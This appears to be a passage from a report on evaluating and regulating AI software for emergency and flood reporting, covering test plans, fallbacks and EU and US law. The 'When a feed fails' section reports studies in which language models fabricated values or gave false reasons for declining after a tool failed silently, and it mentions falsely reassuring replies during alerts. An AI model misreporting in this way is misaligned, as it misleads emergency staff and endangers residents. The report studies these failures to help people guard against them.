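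Requiring two sources to confirm that a street is safe causes delay. When the street is safe, a single source will correctly report this 90% of the time, but two will both do so only 81% of the time. If one source is a gauge that reports every 15 minutes and the other is a crew that takes 40 minutes to reach the street, residents have to wait for the crew. An agency can shorten the wait by sending the crew as soon as the first source reports that the street is safe.

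The evidence for the dashboard's rule comes from its developer. All 198 automated tests pass, and they fully guard against 8 of the 12 failure types the developer tried. The tests show that the code follows its rules but do not measure how often its all-clears would be right. An official source can also be wrong or out of date.

A rule that controls only the "evacuation lifted" field has another gap, because the text beside it can still sound reassuring. None of the falsely reassuring replies in Fadurudeen's study explicitly denied that an alert existed. Every report should therefore open with a line on active alerts, copied by code from the official feed so that the model cannot omit or soften it.

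### When a feed fails

A model can report a failure only if something shows that one has occurred. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, for values that it could get only from a tool, such as a sensor reading. Every tool returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. How the tool failed made an enormous difference:

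| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An explicit error or timeout | 0.0% |
| A response that stopped before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| A placeholder for a hidden value | 45.3% |

All but the first came with a status of "ok". This fits Fadurudeen's study, where telling a model to admit the blind spot did not help if it had received no error message. Truncated data caused few problems here but many in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues. Here the value was obviously missing, whereas half a table of figures still gives a plausible total.

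The best remedy is probably to flag every failure before the data reaches the model. Code can check each reading's age, range and completeness, and substitute an error message for any reading that fails. Sethi and colleagues propose this but have not tested it.

Researchers tested an instruction that the model must begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to verify the data, without naming a failure option, reduced them only to 6.5%. Adding the status line to the standard instructions of CrewAI, a widely available framework for building agents, cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1%. Software can read the line and hold back any answer marked FAILED. It should also hold back answers without the line, since nearly half of those contained fabrications.

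The line takes no noticeable time to write, but it could cause needless refusals. Every tool in this experiment failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. An agency has to include working feeds in its own tests to find out how often the model rejects good data.

When the system refuses to give an output, it must also not leave an empty panel on the map, which users could mistake for a sign that nothing is wrong. It would be better to show "No gauge data since 17:10. Last level 2.1 m. Call the river authority", with the telephone number beside it.

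### Working without the system

When the software withholds an answer, staff need a manual way to find it. This fallback needs a clear trigger, a person on each shift with the authority to switch to it, and contact lists, maps and logs that work without the network. It also needs a rule for handling messages that the software has collected but not yet processed, because these are easy to lose in the changeover.

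No controlled test of such a fallback in crisis work appears to exist. Volunteers in Haiti translated and mapped tens of thousands of messages, but there were many of them and they had weeks to do it. Losing software is less disruptive when it adds to a working process than when it has replaced one. In Copenhagen, the software processed only three quarters of the calls, but the service continued because dispatchers were answering every call anyway.

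The main drawback of working without the software is that staff can read fewer messages. If each officer reads one every 30 seconds and 1,000 arrive each hour, three officers will read 360 an hour and leave 640 unread. The agency must decide beforehand what to read first, such as emergency calls and then posts from the worst-hit streets. Searching for the word "trapped" would be faster, but it would miss the post from Mill Street. Staff also need practice working without the software, so an agency should schedule some shifts that way.

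### Replay, silent running and planted errors

Replay means giving the software the messages, readings and alerts from a past event in the order they arrived, without any later information. Evaluators then compare its reports with what actually happened. Replay is inexpensive and repeatable, and nobody gets hurt. But an LLM's training data may include accounts of a famous flood, so at least one test event should be more recent than that data or absent from the public record. Incident logs also omit people who never reached the emergency services, and replay cannot show how officers would have acted on the reports.

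In silent running, the software processes live data, but its reports go only to evaluators. This exposes faults that tests on tidy archived data would miss, such as overloaded servers or a feed that changes format overnight. It also raises an ethical problem, because the software may find a trapped person whom the dispatchers have missed. One evaluator should therefore be able to pass on reports of life-threatening emergencies for checking, and should record each time they do, because it affects the comparison between the software and the dispatchers.

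Neither method tests the staff, so an agency also needs an exercise in which they work at normal speed while organisers plant errors at different stages. An organiser might freeze a gauge reading, supply yesterday's list of shelters, add two reworded copies of one false post, or have a supervisor insist that the levee is sound. People look harder when they expect mistakes, so some scenarios should contain no planted errors.

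An agency should score reports against correct answers prepared in advance. Kaynar and colleagues found that two LLM judges often disagreed when they sorted runs by type of behaviour (a kappa of 0.58). The judges agreed far more when they compared the final answer with the known truth and classed it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure (a kappa of 0.91).

### A test plan for a flood-report system

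Suppose a county wants software to read posts, call notes, gauges and official alerts, and draft a flood report every 30 minutes. The limits in this plan are invented starting points, and the county should adjust them based on how much harm its own errors would cause.

| Stage | What happens | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The software processes five past floods and 30 quiet days, with faults planted in a tenth of the feed readings | Three weeks |
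| Silent running | It runs on live data, and only evaluators see the reports | One flood season with at least three warnings |
| Exercise | Twelve duty officers handle simulated floods, each both with and without the software | Two days |
| Limited use | Officers see the reports but continue their current practice | Three months |

Before the replay, two people from outside the project use incident logs, crew reports and alert archives to list the critical facts for each half hour. These are the people who need rescue, closed roads, open shelters and active alerts. A third person settles disagreements. The software has to meet these limits in the replay and again in silent running, except that the first applies to the replay alone:

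| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reports that imply calm during an official alert | None in 300 separate alerts |
| Critical claims that no source supports | At most 1% |
| Critical facts missing from the report | At most 5%, and no more than in the officers' own reports |
| Failed feeds that the report marks as failed | At least 99% |
| Working feeds that the report marks as failed | At most 2% |
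| Median time from a message's arrival to its appearance in a report | No longer than now |

Even if the system gives no false reassurance in 300 alerts, its true rate of false reassurance could still be about 1%. Ten reports written during one alert do not count as ten tests, because they are likely to share the same mistake. Few counties have had 300 alerts, so this county would have to use the weather service's archived cases from other areas.

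In the exercise, officers using the software must make the right decision at least as often and as quickly as they do without it. They must also correct more errors in its output than they introduce. If they fail either test, the county should not proceed to limited use, however accurate the reports are by themselves.

During limited use, the duty officer switches the software off at once if a report implies that an area is safe during an official alert, or if an all-clear appears without two independent sources. The software also stops if the official alert feed has sent nothing for five minutes. Any officer on duty can stop it alone, but restarting it after an error requires an evaluator with no stake in the project.

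Detecting slower deterioration requires a statistical rule. Each week, evaluators check 100 randomly chosen critical claims and suspend the software if four or more lack support. If the true error rate is 1%, this will cause a needless suspension in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check has a 74% chance of catching it each week.

If the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its settings, the software goes back to replay. The trial ends if two suspensions within the three months have the same cause.

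### Binding law in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats some emergency systems as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording, which covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and to triage emergency patients. The Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU that sell systems there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

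Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no figure, so an agency still needs its own thresholds. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign competent people to this work, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties match many of the safeguards above, but the dispatch trials in Copenhagen and Sweden suggest that an agency could satisfy the oversight duty and still catch few errors.

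Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ordinary police or ambulance dispatch is not exempt merely because it concerns public safety. Article 46 makes a narrower exception, which lets civil protection and law enforcement authorities facing an imminent threat to life start using a high-risk system before it is officially authorised, provided they apply for authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the outputs, although they may already have acted on them.

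These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for emergency-call and dispatch systems and the Act's other listed uses. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

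Systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that starts using dispatch software in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Some rules are already in force, including a requirement since August 2026 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which affects automated non-emergency lines.

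### The European Commission's guidance

The Commission has published its reading of which emergency systems are high-risk in the European Commission's *Essential Services* and in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). This guidance is not binding, but agencies and suppliers will probably follow it. *Essential Services* gives these examples:

| System | Commission's reading |
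|---|---|
| Ranks 112 calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Transcribes unclear calls and picks out keywords | Not covered |
| Watches social media, weather and seismic data for signs of disaster | Not covered |
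| Interprets flood data before an emergency, for a commander to evaluate | Covered but exempt |
| Shows responders facts about a site without ranking casualties | Covered but exempt |

Under this reading, the cardiac arrest software in Copenhagen would be high-risk even though a dispatcher made every decision. Lim writes that the Act treats disaster-related decision systems as high-risk, which is broader than the Commission's interpretation. A flood-report system that only compiles facts would probably not be subject to the duties, but it would become high-risk if it ranked households for rescue.

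The risk categories are a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. A transcript that turns "not breathing" into "breathing" could delay an ambulance as much as a wrong urgency score could. An agency should test a transcription tool as carefully as a tool that scores urgency, although the guidance places transcription outside the high-risk rules.

### US federal requirements

US federal rules on AI mainly govern the government's own use of it. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies but excludes national security systems. It treats an AI system as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health or public safety. Agencies had one year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring, staff training and human oversight for these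 systems. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

A July 2025 executive order requires LLMs bought by federal agencies to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "unknown" field serves a similar purpose, though the order does not prescribe a format or an error rate.

Neither document binds the city and county centres that answer most 911 calls, and no federal statute appears to set accuracy standards for the AI they use. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. A county that wants enforceable standards therefore has to write them into its contract, including access to the system's logs, the right to run its own replay tests, and advance notice of any change to the model.
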